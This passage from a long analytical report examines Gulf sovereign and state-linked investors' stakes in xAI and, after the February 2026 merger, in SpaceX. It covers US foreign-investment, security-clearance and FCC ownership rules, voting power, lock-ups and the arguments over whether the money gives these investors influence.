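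Humain also has a lot to lose from a quarrel, which would reduce the value of its own $3 billion investment. It needs Washington's permission to buy more chips, and Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that both Humain and G42 want to stay within the American AI ecosystem. The US government therefore has some leverage over Humain as well, although it might not use that leverage to protect xAI.

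US rules deal with these roles separately. CFIUS can examine the shares and the rights attached to them, while Commerce licenses the chips. A contract to rent a building in Saudi Arabia or to sell Grok to a ministry is not an investment in a US business, so CFIUS would not normally review it. If the rental contract gave Humain technical information about Grok, lawyers could argue over whether that access came from the investment or from an ordinary commercial deal. Humain made it harder to argue that the access was commercial when it announced that its investment "builds on" the data-centre partnership.

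## February 2026: the stakes become SpaceX shares, and defence and licence rules apply

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX absorbed xAI, and xAI's Gulf investors became SpaceX shareholders. SpaceX does classified work for the US government and needs radio licences to run its Starlink internet satellites. Two more sets of US rules on foreign ownership therefore became relevant to the Gulf stakes, whether or not CFIUS ever examined those stakes.

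### What the exchange did to a stake

xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*. An unnamed source said the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* gave an expected price of about $527 for each share of the combined company, which made an xAI share worth about $75.50 (0.1433 × 527). Some xAI executives could take almost exactly that amount, $75.46, in cash.

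A holder of one million xAI shares would have received 143,300 SpaceX shares. SpaceX split its stock five for one in May 2026, so the same holder would now have 716,500.

xAI's former owners together received 20% of the combined company ($250 billion of $1.25 trillion). Each owner's percentage fell by four-fifths, but each holding kept its value because the combined company was worth five times as much as xAI. EnterpriseAM cited a Bloomberg estimate that Humain's stake became 0.24% of the combined company, which matches $3 billion divided by $1.25 trillion.

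| Holder | Share of xAI | Share of SpaceX after the exchange |
|---|---:|---:|
| All xAI shareholders | 100% | 20% |
| Kingdom Holding | 1.8% | 0.36% |
| Humain, if xAI's $230bn value included the Series E money | 1.3% | 0.26% |
| Humain, if it did not | 1.2% | 0.24% |

As in the X merger, Musk controlled both companies. The exchange ratio gave xAI's owners slightly less than the 22% or so of the combined company that the latest valuations implied. Those valuations were $800 billion for SpaceX, from a recent sale of insiders' shares, and $230 billion for xAI. The difference mattered less to Oman's OIA because it already owned stock in SpaceX as well as xAI.

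The two-step merger left the lab inside a company that SpaceX wholly owns. The Gulf investors no longer hold shares in the lab itself, and any vote or veto attached to their xAI preferred stock ended with that stock. An investor could still have rights under a side agreement if SpaceX took over an existing one or offered a new one.

### Could CFIUS review the exchange itself?

An exchange of shares can be a transaction under the CFIUS rules, which cover mergers and acquisitions of an ownership interest however the buyer pays. Humain gave up shares in one US business and acquired shares in another. The stock split in May was different, because the rules exempt splits that bring the holder no new control or special rights.

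American antitrust officials also treated a conversion of xAI stock as an acquisition. Tesla, Musk's car company, needed government clearance to turn its xAI investment into SpaceX shares, and the filings named Tesla as the acquirer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). This does not bind CFIUS, which applies a different law. The Gulf investors did not necessarily have to make antitrust filings either, because antitrust law exempts stakes of up to 10% held purely as an investment.

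Even if the exchange was a transaction, CFIUS would have jurisdiction only if it also met the test for control or for a covered investment. Control is implausible for a 0.24% stake in a company that Musk controls. A covered investment is possible, because SpaceX is almost certainly a TID US business. SpaceX told investors that US arms-export rules cover its launch and satellite operations, and CFIUS treats technologies on the arms-export list as critical technologies.

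Special rights mattered more once the stakes became SpaceX shares. When xAI's status depended on its users' data or on an unenforced export rule, lawyers could argue over whether a shareholder's access to technical information counted. An observer seat at SpaceX, or access to unpublished details of its rockets, would clearly bring a small Gulf stake under review. Such a stake would normally also require a filing at least 30 days before closing, because sending rocket technology to Saudi Arabia or Qatar needs an American licence.

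The merger closed on 2 February, so that deadline was 3 January, three days before xAI announced Series E. The timing suggests that the companies did not think the exchange gave Humain such rights, though they could have filed early and confidentially. If no Gulf investor received special rights, CFIUS had no jurisdiction over any of these exchanges.

### How FOCI works

The rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) apply to the contractor, not just to a particular deal. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) currently examines FOCI only when a contractor needs access to classified information, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). Such a contractor needs a facility clearance, which is official approval to handle that information.

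DCSA considers a company to be under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to "direct or decide matters affecting the management or operations" of the company in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. Senator Warren's office (2026) quoted this definition in a letter to the Pentagon about SpaceX. A foreign interest's power can be indirect, so a loan or an important contract can matter as well as shares.

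The process begins with Standard Form 328, on which a company must disclose its foreign interests. They include:

- any foreign person that owns 5% or more of any class of its shares;
- foreign directors, and any foreign power to choose directors or managers;
- contracts with foreign persons, and debts to them;
- substantial income from foreign sources;
- shares held by nominees that do not identify the real owner, if they carry 10% or more of the votes.

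Humain's stake in SpaceX is far below the 5% threshold. Its earlier stake in xAI might have crossed it, because the test applies to each class of shares and Humain supplied 15% of the money in Series E. The plan for a Saudi data centre is a contract with a foreign state-owned company, so SpaceX would probably have to disclose it even if Humain owned no shares.

DCSA then weighs how serious the influence is, based on the foreign country's record of spying on the United States, the sensitivity of the information involved, the company's record of obeying the rules, and any security agreements between the two governments. It also considers whether the foreign holder has a majority or substantial minority stake, and whether a foreign government owns that holder. State ownership would count against QIA or Humain, but the small size of the holding would count in the investor's favour.

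If DCSA finds FOCI, it chooses a remedy that fits the investor's power.

| Investor's position | Usual remedy | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake, no right to appoint a director | Board resolution | The board formally acknowledges the investor and undertakes to keep it away from classified information |
| Minority stake with a right to a director, but no control | Security control agreement | The investor keeps its director, and the company adds at least one independent director whom the government has approved |
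| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | Independent directors outnumber the investor's, and access to the most sensitive information may need extra approval |
| Effective ownership or control that needs stronger separation | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens cast the investor's votes, and the investor keeps a say only in a few major decisions, such as a sale of the company |

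A Gulf fund's stake of a fraction of 1%, with no right to a board seat, would require a board resolution at most, and DCSA could decide that it needs no remedy. A proxy agreement would make no sense for such a stake because Musk has the controlling votes.

DCSA can suspend or withdraw a company's clearance, but unlike the president after a CFIUS review, it cannot order an investor to sell, so the penalty falls mainly on the company. The threat of losing a clearance is serious for SpaceX, which earned about a fifth of its 2025 revenue from federal agencies and warned investors that it could lose classified contracts if it failed to keep its clearances. SpaceX therefore has a financial reason to refuse a Gulf investor any right that would worry DCSA.

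### The plan to cover unclassified contracts

On 7 May 2026 the Pentagon proposed to extend FOCI checks to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. The proposal carries out two laws that Congress passed for the 2020 and 2021 fiscal years (Clifford Chance, 2026). Contractors would have to name their beneficial owners, the people or bodies that really own or control the shares, and keep the information up to date.

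A company would have to submit its form before it could win a contract. If DCSA found a risk that could be reduced, the company would have to agree to put a remedy in place within 90 days, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense contractors must disclose thy owner* (2026). Contracting officers could award the contract only to a company that DCSA had marked as eligible.

Commercial products and services would generally be exempt. A senior Pentagon official could remove the exemption from a contract that put sensitive data or systems at risk (Covington, *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements*, 2026), but the proposal gives little guidance on when that would happen. The exemption could decide whether the rule applies to Grok. A standard subscription for Pentagon staff looks like a commercial service, while a version that handles military plans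 would be more likely to face review.

The rule was still a proposal when public comments closed on 6 July 2026. Congress was also considering a wider version. In June, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to lower the threshold from $5 million to $500,000, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put that change into its annual defence bill. That bill was awaiting a full Senate vote in July.

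The committee left out the senators' proposal to change the definition of a beneficial owner. The Pentagon's proposal uses the definition in securities law, which depends mainly on who can vote or sell the shares. A foreign investor in an American fund could therefore stay off the contractor's list if it leaves those decisions to the fund's manager.

### xAI's defence work before the merger

xAI was already a Pentagon supplier. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In December the department announced that it would add Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI service for military and civilian staff, and that Grok would be able to handle controlled but unclassified information. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that leading AI models would soon run on the department's classified networks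 too.

It is unclear whether xAI had a facility clearance of its own before February. Unclassified work did not require one, and government employees or a cleared contractor can run a model on a classified network without giving its developer's staff access. xAI's Pentagon contract is therefore poor evidence that DCSA had examined the company's Gulf shareholders.

xAI did not automatically get SpaceX's clearance when SpaceX bought it, because DCSA clears each company in a group separately. If the xAI subsidiary applies for its own clearance, DCSA will review its ownership up to SpaceX's shareholders. By then, the Gulf funds will own a much smaller percentage of SpaceX than they did of xAI.

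### Radio licences

Foreign ownership can also affect a company's right to use radio spectrum, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses. By law, foreigners may together hold no more than 20% of certain licence holders directly, or 25% of an American parent company that controls one. Latham & Watkins' *FCC Streamlines Foreign Ownership Rules and Codifies Existing Practices* notes that the FCC can allow more if it finds that this serves the public interest. To request this, the company must petition for a declaratory ruling.

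These limits apply only to licences for broadcasters, some aeronautical stations and common carriers (FCC, 2026). A common carrier is a company that offers a communications service to the public on general terms, like a telephone network. Blair Levin, an analyst and former FCC chief of staff, thought the limits probably did not govern the licences that SpaceX was buying from the satellite company EchoStar, because SpaceX would not operate as a common carrier (Broadband Breakfast, *Levin*, 2025).

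Even where the limits apply, the xAI exchange could not have broken the 25% limit by itself, because xAI's owners together received only 20% of the combined company, and Musk and other Americans held much of that. SpaceX is not known to have petitioned for permission to exceed the limits. However, the limits apply to the combined holdings of all foreign shareholders, and SpaceX's total is not public.

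The FCC has dealt with a challenge to SpaceX's ownership, but it concerned China. In October 2025 the watchdog group Frequency Forward asked the commission to hold a hearing before approving the $17 billion EchoStar purchase. The group argued that Musk's business in China put him under the influence of the Chinese Communist Party, and cited court testimony about Chinese investors in SpaceX.

SpaceX replied that it had disclosed every holder of 10% or more and none was a Chinese citizen. In an earlier filing, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, SpaceX named Musk's trust as the only such holder, with 41.7% of the stock and 79.8% of the votes. Two FCC bureau chiefs rejected the challenge on 12 May 2026 and approved the purchase. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) found that the press articles did not show any Chinese investor in SpaceX large enough to require disclosure.

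That finding does not mean SpaceX had no Chinese investors. The 10% threshold can miss Gulf investors too, since Humain could multiply its stake by 40 and remain below it. The FCC's approval therefore does not show whether officials had considered the Gulf holders.

### The letter from Senators Warren and Kim

Warren and Senator Andy Kim wrote to Hegseth on 5 February 2026, three days after the merger, about reports that SpaceX had accepted money from Chinese investors, some of it through offshore companies. They worried that such investors might learn about SpaceX's contracts or supply chain, and said the purchase of xAI made their questions more urgent.

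The senators asked how many SpaceX shares belonged to investors with ties to China or other adversary countries, and whether those investors could see nonpublic information. They also asked whether SpaceX was under FOCI mitigation, and whether the Pentagon had reviewed the company's ownership or consulted CFIUS. Senator Warren's office noted that no public information showed what percentage of SpaceX belonged to Chinese investors or whether they had any influence over its governance.

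The senators asked for answers by 20 February, but it is unclear whether Hegseth gave them. SpaceX's prospectus helps a little with the question about mitigation by confirming that some of the company's contracts require facility clearances. A company can normally keep a clearance only if DCSA has found no FOCI or has accepted a plan to deal with it, so one of these was probably true of SpaceX. The statement about clearances does not show which.

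The senators asked no questions about Gulf investors, although Senator Murphy had asked in October 2022 for a review of Saudi investment in Twitter, a company with no comparable role in national defence.

### Owners behind the funds

Gulf interest in SpaceX predates the merger, and some of it is hard to see. In June 2026 ProPublica published details of a list of investors in funds run by Tomales Bay Capital, an American firm that bought SpaceX stock and sold parts of it to others. The list came from a Delaware lawsuit, and ProPublica had to go to the state's supreme court to obtain it.

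Funds connected to Bracket Capital, an investment firm with an office in Qatar, put about $48 million into the Tomales Bay funds between 2017 and 2020. Iqbaljit Kahlon, who runs Tomales Bay, had told SpaceX's finance chief in an email that Bracket had money from the Qatari royal family, but it is unclear from the records whether Bracket made these investments for the family or for another client. AM FIG Cayman Limited, a company with an address in Doha, invested about $10 million more in 2020. Its owner is unknown.

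At SpaceX's 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion, $48 million would have bought about 0.14% of the company, more than half the percentage Humain later received for $3 billion. This estimate is rough because Bracket invested at several prices, later share sales diluted early holders, and some of the Tomales Bay funds may have owned other companies too.

An investor can hide in such an arrangement without breaking any rule. SpaceX's shareholder list may name only the fund. The fund's private records show who invested in it, but an investor can be a shell company, which exists only to hold assets. An outsider would then need the shell's records too, and neither Delaware nor the Cayman Islands generally makes a company's real owners public. In the Qatari case, Kahlon's email shows that SpaceX's management knew more about the source of the money than the public did.

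Whether these investors learned anything sensitive is disputed. In 2021 Kahlon offered a potential investor in China quarterly business updates, visits to SpaceX and interviews with its finance chief, according to minutes of the meeting. Tomales Bay's lawyer said its investors had received nothing about SpaceX beyond fund accounts with quarterly valuations. If he is right, the Qatari investors had less access than an ordinary shareholder with information rights, and CFIUS would have had little basis for a review. The minutes record an offer to one potential investor and do not show that anyone in Qatar received the same access.

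### Why Chinese money gets more attention

ProPublica singled out at least a dozen foreign investors, most with addresses in China, Hong Kong or Russia. They invested between $800,000 and $40 million each and appeared to be private businesspeople or their children. The known Gulf investors include state funds and state-owned companies, and Humain alone invested 75 times as much as the largest investor ProPublica singled out. Based on size and closeness to a government, the Gulf investments would deserve more scrutiny.

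The main argument for treating China more strictly is about intent. The US government alleges that China uses investments in sensitive industries to spy and to obtain advanced technology. Warren and Kim pointed out that Chinese defence scientists had urged their government to develop ways to disable Starlink. Qatar and Saudi Arabia are American security partners that buy American weapons, and Qatar hosts a large US air base. Neither country has a known programme to attack SpaceX's satellites.

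Some US rules now distinguish between investors from adversary countries and those from allied ones. Since January 2026 the FCC has required nearly all its licence holders to report whether a "foreign adversary" controls them, and it counts a 10% stake as control. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Adopts New Foreign Adversary Attestation and Disclosure Rules Impacting Satellite Operators* lists the adversaries, which include China, Russia and Iran but no Gulf state. The Senate's defence bill would create an office to track "adversarial capital" in the defence industry. Trump's 2025 investment policy promised allied funds faster CFIUS review.

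SpaceX has made a similar distinction itself. In 2021 it cancelled a $50 million investment from a Chinese company after the deal became public, and in June 2026 it barred buyers from China and Hong Kong from its public offering. xAI, by contrast, named QIA and MGX in its funding announcements.

But Chinese investors have faced more suspicion than official action. Levin predicted that the FCC would at most make SpaceX remove a Chinese holder, and thought Musk's good relations with the Trump administration would help the company. In another case, the FCC accepted a stake of less than 5% in the film company Skydance held by Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The FCC said it would have been concerned if Tencent had control or access to confidential information.

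CFIUS and DCSA look for control and access in investors from any country. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, the former CFIUS staff member, told ProPublica that the key question about the Chinese investors was whether they had obtained nonpublic information that they could pass to competitors. A friendly government's fund could do that too, particularly if it also owned shares in Chinese technology companies. The FCC's list of adversaries would not cover such a fund.

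## June to December 2026: the stock market listing and the rights that remain

SpaceX (2026) priced its shares at $135 on 11 June, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The company sold 555.6 million new shares for $75 billion. SpaceX (2026) announced that the banks running the sale then used their full option to buy another 83.3 million shares. That brought the total to about $86 billion. xAI's former Gulf investors now hold shares that they can eventually sell to anyone but that give them very little say in the company.

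### How many votes a Gulf stake carries

SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. The public bought Class A shares, and most of the Gulf investors' shares are probably Class A too. Under the merger agreement, SpaceX exchanged xAI's low-vote stock for Class A shares and xAI's high-vote stock for Class B. It also converted xAI's promises of unissued Series E stock into rights to Class A shares. Series E was evidently low-vote stock, so Humain, QIA and MGX would have received Class A shares for what they bought in that round.

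What the Gulf investors received for their older xAI stock is less certain. In May 2026 shareholders other than Musk owned about 384 million Class B shares, and some Gulf investors could have been among them. But SpaceX had to name in its prospectus every shareholder it knew to own more than 5% of either class, and it named none from the Gulf.

After the offering, there were about 7.46 billion Class A shares and 5.70 billion Class B shares, or 13.16 billion in total, carrying 64.4 billion votes. A 0.24% stake, roughly what Humain received in the merger, is 31.6 million shares. If they are all Class A, they carry about 0.05% of the votes.

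| Holder | Shares | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Musk | 6.07 billion | 46% | 82.3% |
| Kingdom Holding (estimate) | 43 million | 0.32% | 0.07% |
| Prince Alwaleed, personally | 38 million | 0.29% | 0.06% |
| A 0.24% stake | 31.6 million | 0.24% | 0.05% |

The rows for the Gulf investors assume that they hold only Class A shares. The estimate for Kingdom Holding starts from its own $4.5 billion valuation of its xAI stake. At the merger price of $75.46 per share, that was about 60 million xAI shares, which became 43 million SpaceX shares after the exchange and the stock split.

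Musk's share of the votes would be 82.4% if the banks had not used their option. The prospectus also gives a higher figure, 84.4%, which includes 350 million Class B shares that he has an option to buy. About a fifth of all the votes come from 1.3 billion Class B shares that he can already vote but has not yet earned. To keep them, he must meet targets that include a Mars colony of a million people and vast data centres in space.

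### Who chooses the board

Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, in a separate vote. SpaceX had eight directors when it filed the prospectus, so Class B holders would choose five. All shareholders vote together on the other three. Musk has a majority in both votes, so he can choose the entire board. None of the eight is known to represent a Gulf investor.

Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. A Gulf fund could not acquire those votes by buying shares, because SpaceX may issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities, and existing ones generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them.

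The board can also create preferred stock with special rights without shareholder approval. If it issued such stock to a Gulf fund, the fund could gain a veto or a board seat that its present shares do not provide. CFIUS could then have grounds to examine the new rights, even if the fund's stake remained small.

### Proposals and lawsuits

A shareholder can ask the others to vote on a proposal, for instance one requiring SpaceX to publish its security rules for foreign data centres. To submit one, a shareholder or group must:

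- own voting shares worth at least $1 million, or 3% of the voting shares;
- hold them for six months before the meeting and until it ends;
- ask the holders of at least 67% of the votes for their support.

At the offer price, $1 million buys about 7,400 shares, so Humain and Kingdom Holding easily meet the ownership test. The third condition, asking holders of 67% of the votes for support, is harder to meet. Shareholders other than Musk have less than 18% of the votes combined, so anyone making a proposal must ask him. The proposal can reach the meeting without his agreement, but it cannot pass if he votes against it.

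The 3% threshold matters more for derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. Shareholders need 3% of all SpaceX shares to bring one, which is about 395 million shares, worth $53 billion at the offer price.

Several investors can combine their shares to reach 3%. Humain, Kingdom Holding and the prince have about 0.85% between them. QIA, MGX and OIA would together need to hold more than 2%, or about $38 billion of stock, which seems unlikely given what is known of their investments. A Gulf investor that believed Musk had harmed SpaceX would probably need help from large American shareholders to reach 3%.

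American pension funds have complained about the same limits. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk and the board, objected that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in running the company. The council, which represents funds and other asset owners with about $5.2 trillion, wanted one vote per share or, failing that, an end to Class B's extra votes within seven years.

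The letter gives 3% as the minimum holding for shareholder proposals too, but omits the $1 million alternative. Its wider complaint is sound. The rules that give pension funds little influence over Musk also prevent a foreign state from gaining much influence by buying Class A shares.

SpaceX also requires shareholders to bring their disputes in the Texas Business Court. If a shareholder sues in another court and that court makes a final decision not to transfer the case to Texas Business Court, the dispute goes to private arbitration. The parties must then file under seal any court papers seeking to confirm or challenge the arbitration award. This rule could hide a future dispute over what SpaceX had promised a Gulf investor. It would not have covered the lawsuits that revealed X's owners and the investors in the Tomales Bay funds, because neither case was between SpaceX and its shareholders.

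### What became of the investors' private rights

Large investors in private companies often have contractual rights to receive company information and to buy shares in later funding rounds. The National Venture Capital Association's model contract, *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2024), also includes registration rights, which help an investor sell its shares to the public. Such contracts normally end the information and purchase rights when the company goes public, because shareholders can then read its published accounts and buy more shares on the market.

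SpaceX has an Investors' Rights Agreement dated 4 August 2020. In the prospectus, SpaceX names companies connected to Musk, Google and the investment firms Valor and DFJ Growth among the parties. It names no Gulf investor, but the list is partial.

The agreement probably also covers at least some of xAI's former outside investors, and Gulf funds may be among them. About 12.2 billion of the roughly 12.5 billion shares that existed before the offering carry registration rights. SpaceX issued 2.2 billion shares in the xAI merger, so most of those must carry the rights. Musk received some of them, but his holdings are too small to account for all the Class A shares that xAI's owners received.

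Registration rights help an investor sell its shares, but they do not help it influence the company. From 11 December 2026, six months after the offering took effect, holders of a majority of the covered shares can require SpaceX to register a sale, generally one worth more than $250 million. Musk owns about half of the covered shares, so a Gulf fund could hardly assemble a majority without him. If SpaceX registers a sale on its own initiative, a smaller holder can ask to add its shares.

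In its account of the agreement, SpaceX describes no continuing information right, veto or observer seat for any outside investor. It also discloses no deal with a Gulf investor in its section on related-person transactions, which covers dealings with directors, senior executives and owners of more than 5% of the stock. That section includes three leases under which xAI is to pay Valor about $20 billion for computing equipment, because Valor's founder is a SpaceX director. Humain owns too little stock for its data-centre contract to be listed there, so the contract's absence is not evidence that it has lapsed.

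The votes and vetoes attached to xAI's preferred stock ended with the merger, but some private contractual rights could have survived. Under the merger agreement, SpaceX issued its shares "in full satisfaction of all rights pertaining to" the old xAI shares. An investor could argue that a right under a separate contract, such as a right to receive quarterly reports, did not pertain to the shares.

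SpaceX's new charter also mentions observers at board meetings, in a clause that frees directors, observers and others from a duty to offer SpaceX certain business opportunities. This suggests that SpaceX wanted to be able to have observers after the listing, but does not show that it has any. The clause would be useful to an observer from a fund invested in several AI companies, although it does not permit the observer to share SpaceX's secrets.

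### No limit on foreign shareholders

SpaceX mentions no limit on foreign ownership in the prospectus's description of its shares, nor any power to cancel a foreign holder's votes or force the holder to sell. American airlines often have such provisions because the law limits foreign ownership of airlines.

SpaceX has no stated power to refuse foreign shareholders. It may not need one, since the FCC's foreign-ownership limits probably don't apply to many of its radio licences. If they did apply to an important licence, SpaceX would have to keep track of foreign shareholders in a stock that people around the world can buy.

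### Gulf orders in the public offering

Before a company lists, its banks collect orders from investors and then decide how many shares each will receive. Investors may get far fewer shares than they ordered, so an order doesn't prove a purchase.

Saudi, Kuwaiti and Qatari funds prepared to order billions of dollars of SpaceX shares, according to Zawya's *Gulf sovereign funds line up multibillion-dollar bids for SpaceX IPO*. Kuwait would be new among Musk's Gulf state investors, because its sovereign wealth fund is not known to have invested in xAI.

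Two days after trading began, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Investors Shape Wall Street's Biggest-Ever IPO* (2026) called Gulf investors the "backbone" of the offering. The newspaper cited last-minute disclosures and the prospectus. Companies normally disclose a large investor's advance commitment on the prospectus cover or in the underwriting section, but SpaceX named no Gulf buyer in either place in the version it filed on 3 June. The reports are good evidence that Gulf funds wanted shares, but the amounts they received remain unconfirmed.

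Even a large purchase would have brought few votes. A fund that received $5 billion of stock would own about 37 million shares, or 0.28% of the company and less than 0.06% of the votes. That would be more shares than Humain received for its $3 billion investment in xAI.

SpaceX also set aside up to 5% of the main offering, worth as much as $3.75 billion, for employees and people chosen by its executives. The executives could choose business partners, and buyers in this programme could sell their shares immediately. Humain was a business partner, but no public list shows who took part.

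The prospectus includes terms for offering shares to certain investors in Dubai, whereas SpaceX reportedly barred buyers from China and Hong Kong. But SpaceX could not control who bought the shares once they were trading on Nasdaq, so an investor in Hong Kong could then try to buy them through a broker.

### How much the Gulf investors could have sold by December

The Gulf investors could not sell the shares they already held on the first day of trading, because everyone who owned SpaceX stock before the offering was subject to a lock-up, a temporary ban on selling. Shares bought in the offering were not restricted, so a Gulf fund could own both locked-up and freely sellable shares.

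Most shareholders had a 180-day lock-up that released their shares in stages. The dates below count from 11 June.

| Release date | Percentage of the holding released | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| After second-quarter results | 20% | 20% |
| 20 August | 7% | 27% |
| 9 September | 7% | 34% |
| 24 September | 7% | 41% |
| 9 October | 7% | 48% |
| 24 October | 7% | 55% |
| After third-quarter results | 28% | 83% |
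| 8 December | The rest | 100% |

Another 10% became available early if the share price closed at $175.50 or more on at least five of the ten trading days up to the second-quarter results. If SpaceX reported its third-quarter results by the mid-November deadline, an investor with the standard lock-up could have sold 83% or 93% of its old shares by 5 December. For a stake of 31.6 million shares, that is about 26 million or 29 million.

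Some large shareholders accepted a longer lock-up. Excluding Musk's shares, it covers about 1.76 billion shares, worth $238 billion at the offer price. None of these can normally be sold on the market before early 2027, and the last restrictions end after SpaceX reports its results for the second quarter of that year. SpaceX has not named these shareholders. If a Gulf fund is among them, it may have been unable to sell any of its covered shares.

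The lock-ups also generally stop investors from borrowing against their shares or hedging them (making a second investment that would pay out if the share price fell). Goldman Sachs, one of the lead banks, can permit an early sale.

Arab News reported in June that Kingdom Holding's stake was worth $6.8 billion after the listing. That was nearly 53% more than its previous value. The stake is about 43 million shares, which implies a price of nearly $160 per share. The company must report important transactions to the Saudi exchange, so a large sale would be hard to hide.

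The $6.8 billion figure dates from June and Humain's 0.24% from the February merger, so neither is evidence of what the company still owned in December. QIA, MGX and OIA had not disclosed the size of their xAI stakes, so there is no firm figure from which to calculate their current holdings.

A better source for state funds is Form 13F, a quarterly list of US-listed shares that large investment managers, possibly including foreign ones, must file with the SEC. Managers have up to 45 days after each quarter to file, so the lists for the quarter ending in September were due in mid-November. The first lists to cover the end of the 180-day lock-up will be due in February 2027. An investor missing from these filings could still hold its shares, because an operating company such as Humain may not count as an investment manager.

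A Gulf investor's percentage stake can also fall without a sale. SpaceX said in its *Current Report on Form 8-K* that it would buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, with $60 billion of new Class A shares, and that it expected to close the deal in the third quarter of 2026. At $135 a share, that would add about 444 million shares and reduce a 0.24% stake to 0.23%. SpaceX's common shareholders have no right to buy new stock to keep their percentage, so a Gulf fund would have to buy more shares on the market to maintain its stake.

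### What listing changes for oversight

The listing gives outsiders much more information about the AI lab. Previously, an investor might have needed a private contract to see xAI's accounts. Now anyone can read that SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of about $2.5 billion. The segment also spent $7.7 billion on equipment and other long-term assets. Information rights therefore give a Gulf investor less of an advantage over other shareholders than they would have in a private xAI.

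Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a listed company that gives market-moving information to an investor who may trade on it must generally publish that information too, unless the investor agrees to keep it confidential. SpaceX could still give Humain private technical details for a data-centre project under such an agreement, although insider-trading law could then prevent Humain from buying or selling SpaceX shares.

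Shareholders must identify themselves if they own more than 5% of a listed class of voting stock. For SpaceX's Class A shares, that is about 373 million shares, worth $50 billion at the offer price, so a foreign fund could own tens of billions of dollars of stock without having to identify itself under this rule. A fund with 5% of Class A would have only about 0.6% of SpaceX's votes.

SpaceX has less control over who owns its shares than xAI had, because a private company chooses who joins its funding rounds and can usually restrict later transfers. Now that SpaceX is listed, it cannot choose who buys its shares on the market and may not know the buyers' names, since brokers and banks often appear as the registered owners. A Gulf fund can therefore add to its stake without negotiating with Musk. CFIUS would normally have no power to review such a purchase, because shares bought on the market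 come with no board seat or access to unpublished technology. An investor would still have to ask SpaceX for either.

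## Whether the money has influenced xAI: the arguments and the evidence

The known Gulf stakes carry so few votes that any influence over xAI must come from something other than voting power. Defenders of the investments think the small number of votes is enough to rule out influence. Critics reply that a company short of cash will try to please a large investor regardless of how many votes the investor holds.

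### The case that the stakes are harmless

The simplest argument against Gulf influence is Musk's control. He has more than 80% of the votes in SpaceX, while Humain and Kingdom Holding have less than 0.1% each on the best estimates. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026), which attacks xAI's rival Anthropic for taking Abu Dhabi's money, concedes that a late investor like MGX probably has a small stake and limited influence.

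The investors say they want returns, and QIA describes its decisions as purely economic. QIA owns shares in Anthropic as well as xAI, and MGX owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). These holdings would fit a fund that expected AI to be profitable but didn't know which lab would win, or a state that wanted a relationship with every leading lab. Owning shares in several rivals also creates a risk, because an investor could learn something at one lab that is useful to another.

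Others defend the money because of what it funds. In a report quoted in Hancock's *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (2026), Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called the Gulf "an external accelerator" for American AI. OpenAI made a similar case in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, citing the UAE's promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. MGX also joined a group that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centres, an American operator, for about $40 billion (The National, 2026).

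Investment pledges add no capacity until the money is spent, and buying an existing company adds none until the new owners build something. But Gulf investors have very probably helped to pay for American capacity, since xAI said it would spend its Series E money on data centres and most of its computing is in the United States. This makes the money useful, which also gives xAI more reason to please those investors.

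### How money could matter without votes

Critics mainly argue that xAI's need for further funding could give its Gulf investors influence. Training frontier models costs more than most labs earn, so labs repeatedly seek money from the few investors who can provide enough. SpaceX's AI business lost about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Circuit's *Gulf funds build future influence in backing Elon Musk's ventures* argues that Middle Eastern investors may gain influence by supplying Musk with long-term capital. It also describes Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund that co-founded MGX, as one of SpaceX's largest outside backers. The size of Mubadala's stake is not public, but SpaceX's prospectus named no Gulf holder above 5%.

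The Nation (2025), a left-wing magazine, applied the same reasoning to the merger of X and xAI. It argued that Musk rescued X's unhappy investors by giving them shares in a fashionable AI company, and that he hoped to regain some favour with the sovereign funds among them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed this view in a 2025 memo telling staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He conceded that this would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over Anthropic. According to WIRED, which obtained the memo, he thought the prospect of money in later rounds would make it harder to refuse an investor's other requests. His admission carries more weight than the same claim from a critic because he wanted the money and had reason to reassure his employees.

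This argument became weaker for xAI in June 2026, when SpaceX raised about $86 billion in its public offering. SpaceX can now sell new shares to anyone. Before that, xAI depended partly on Gulf money. Humain supplied 15% of the Series E funding, and losing it would have hurt xAI, though xAI could perhaps have raised the money elsewhere.

A Gulf government can also put pressure on xAI without investing in it. It can offer land and power for a data centre, or decide whether its ministries buy Grok. It can deal with Musk personally, or bypass him and deal with the US government. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) argues that Trump's approach to the region is transactional, and that he wants both to enrich himself and to ensure that American companies dominate the region's markets. On that account, the bargain between governments matters much more than who owns shares in a lab.

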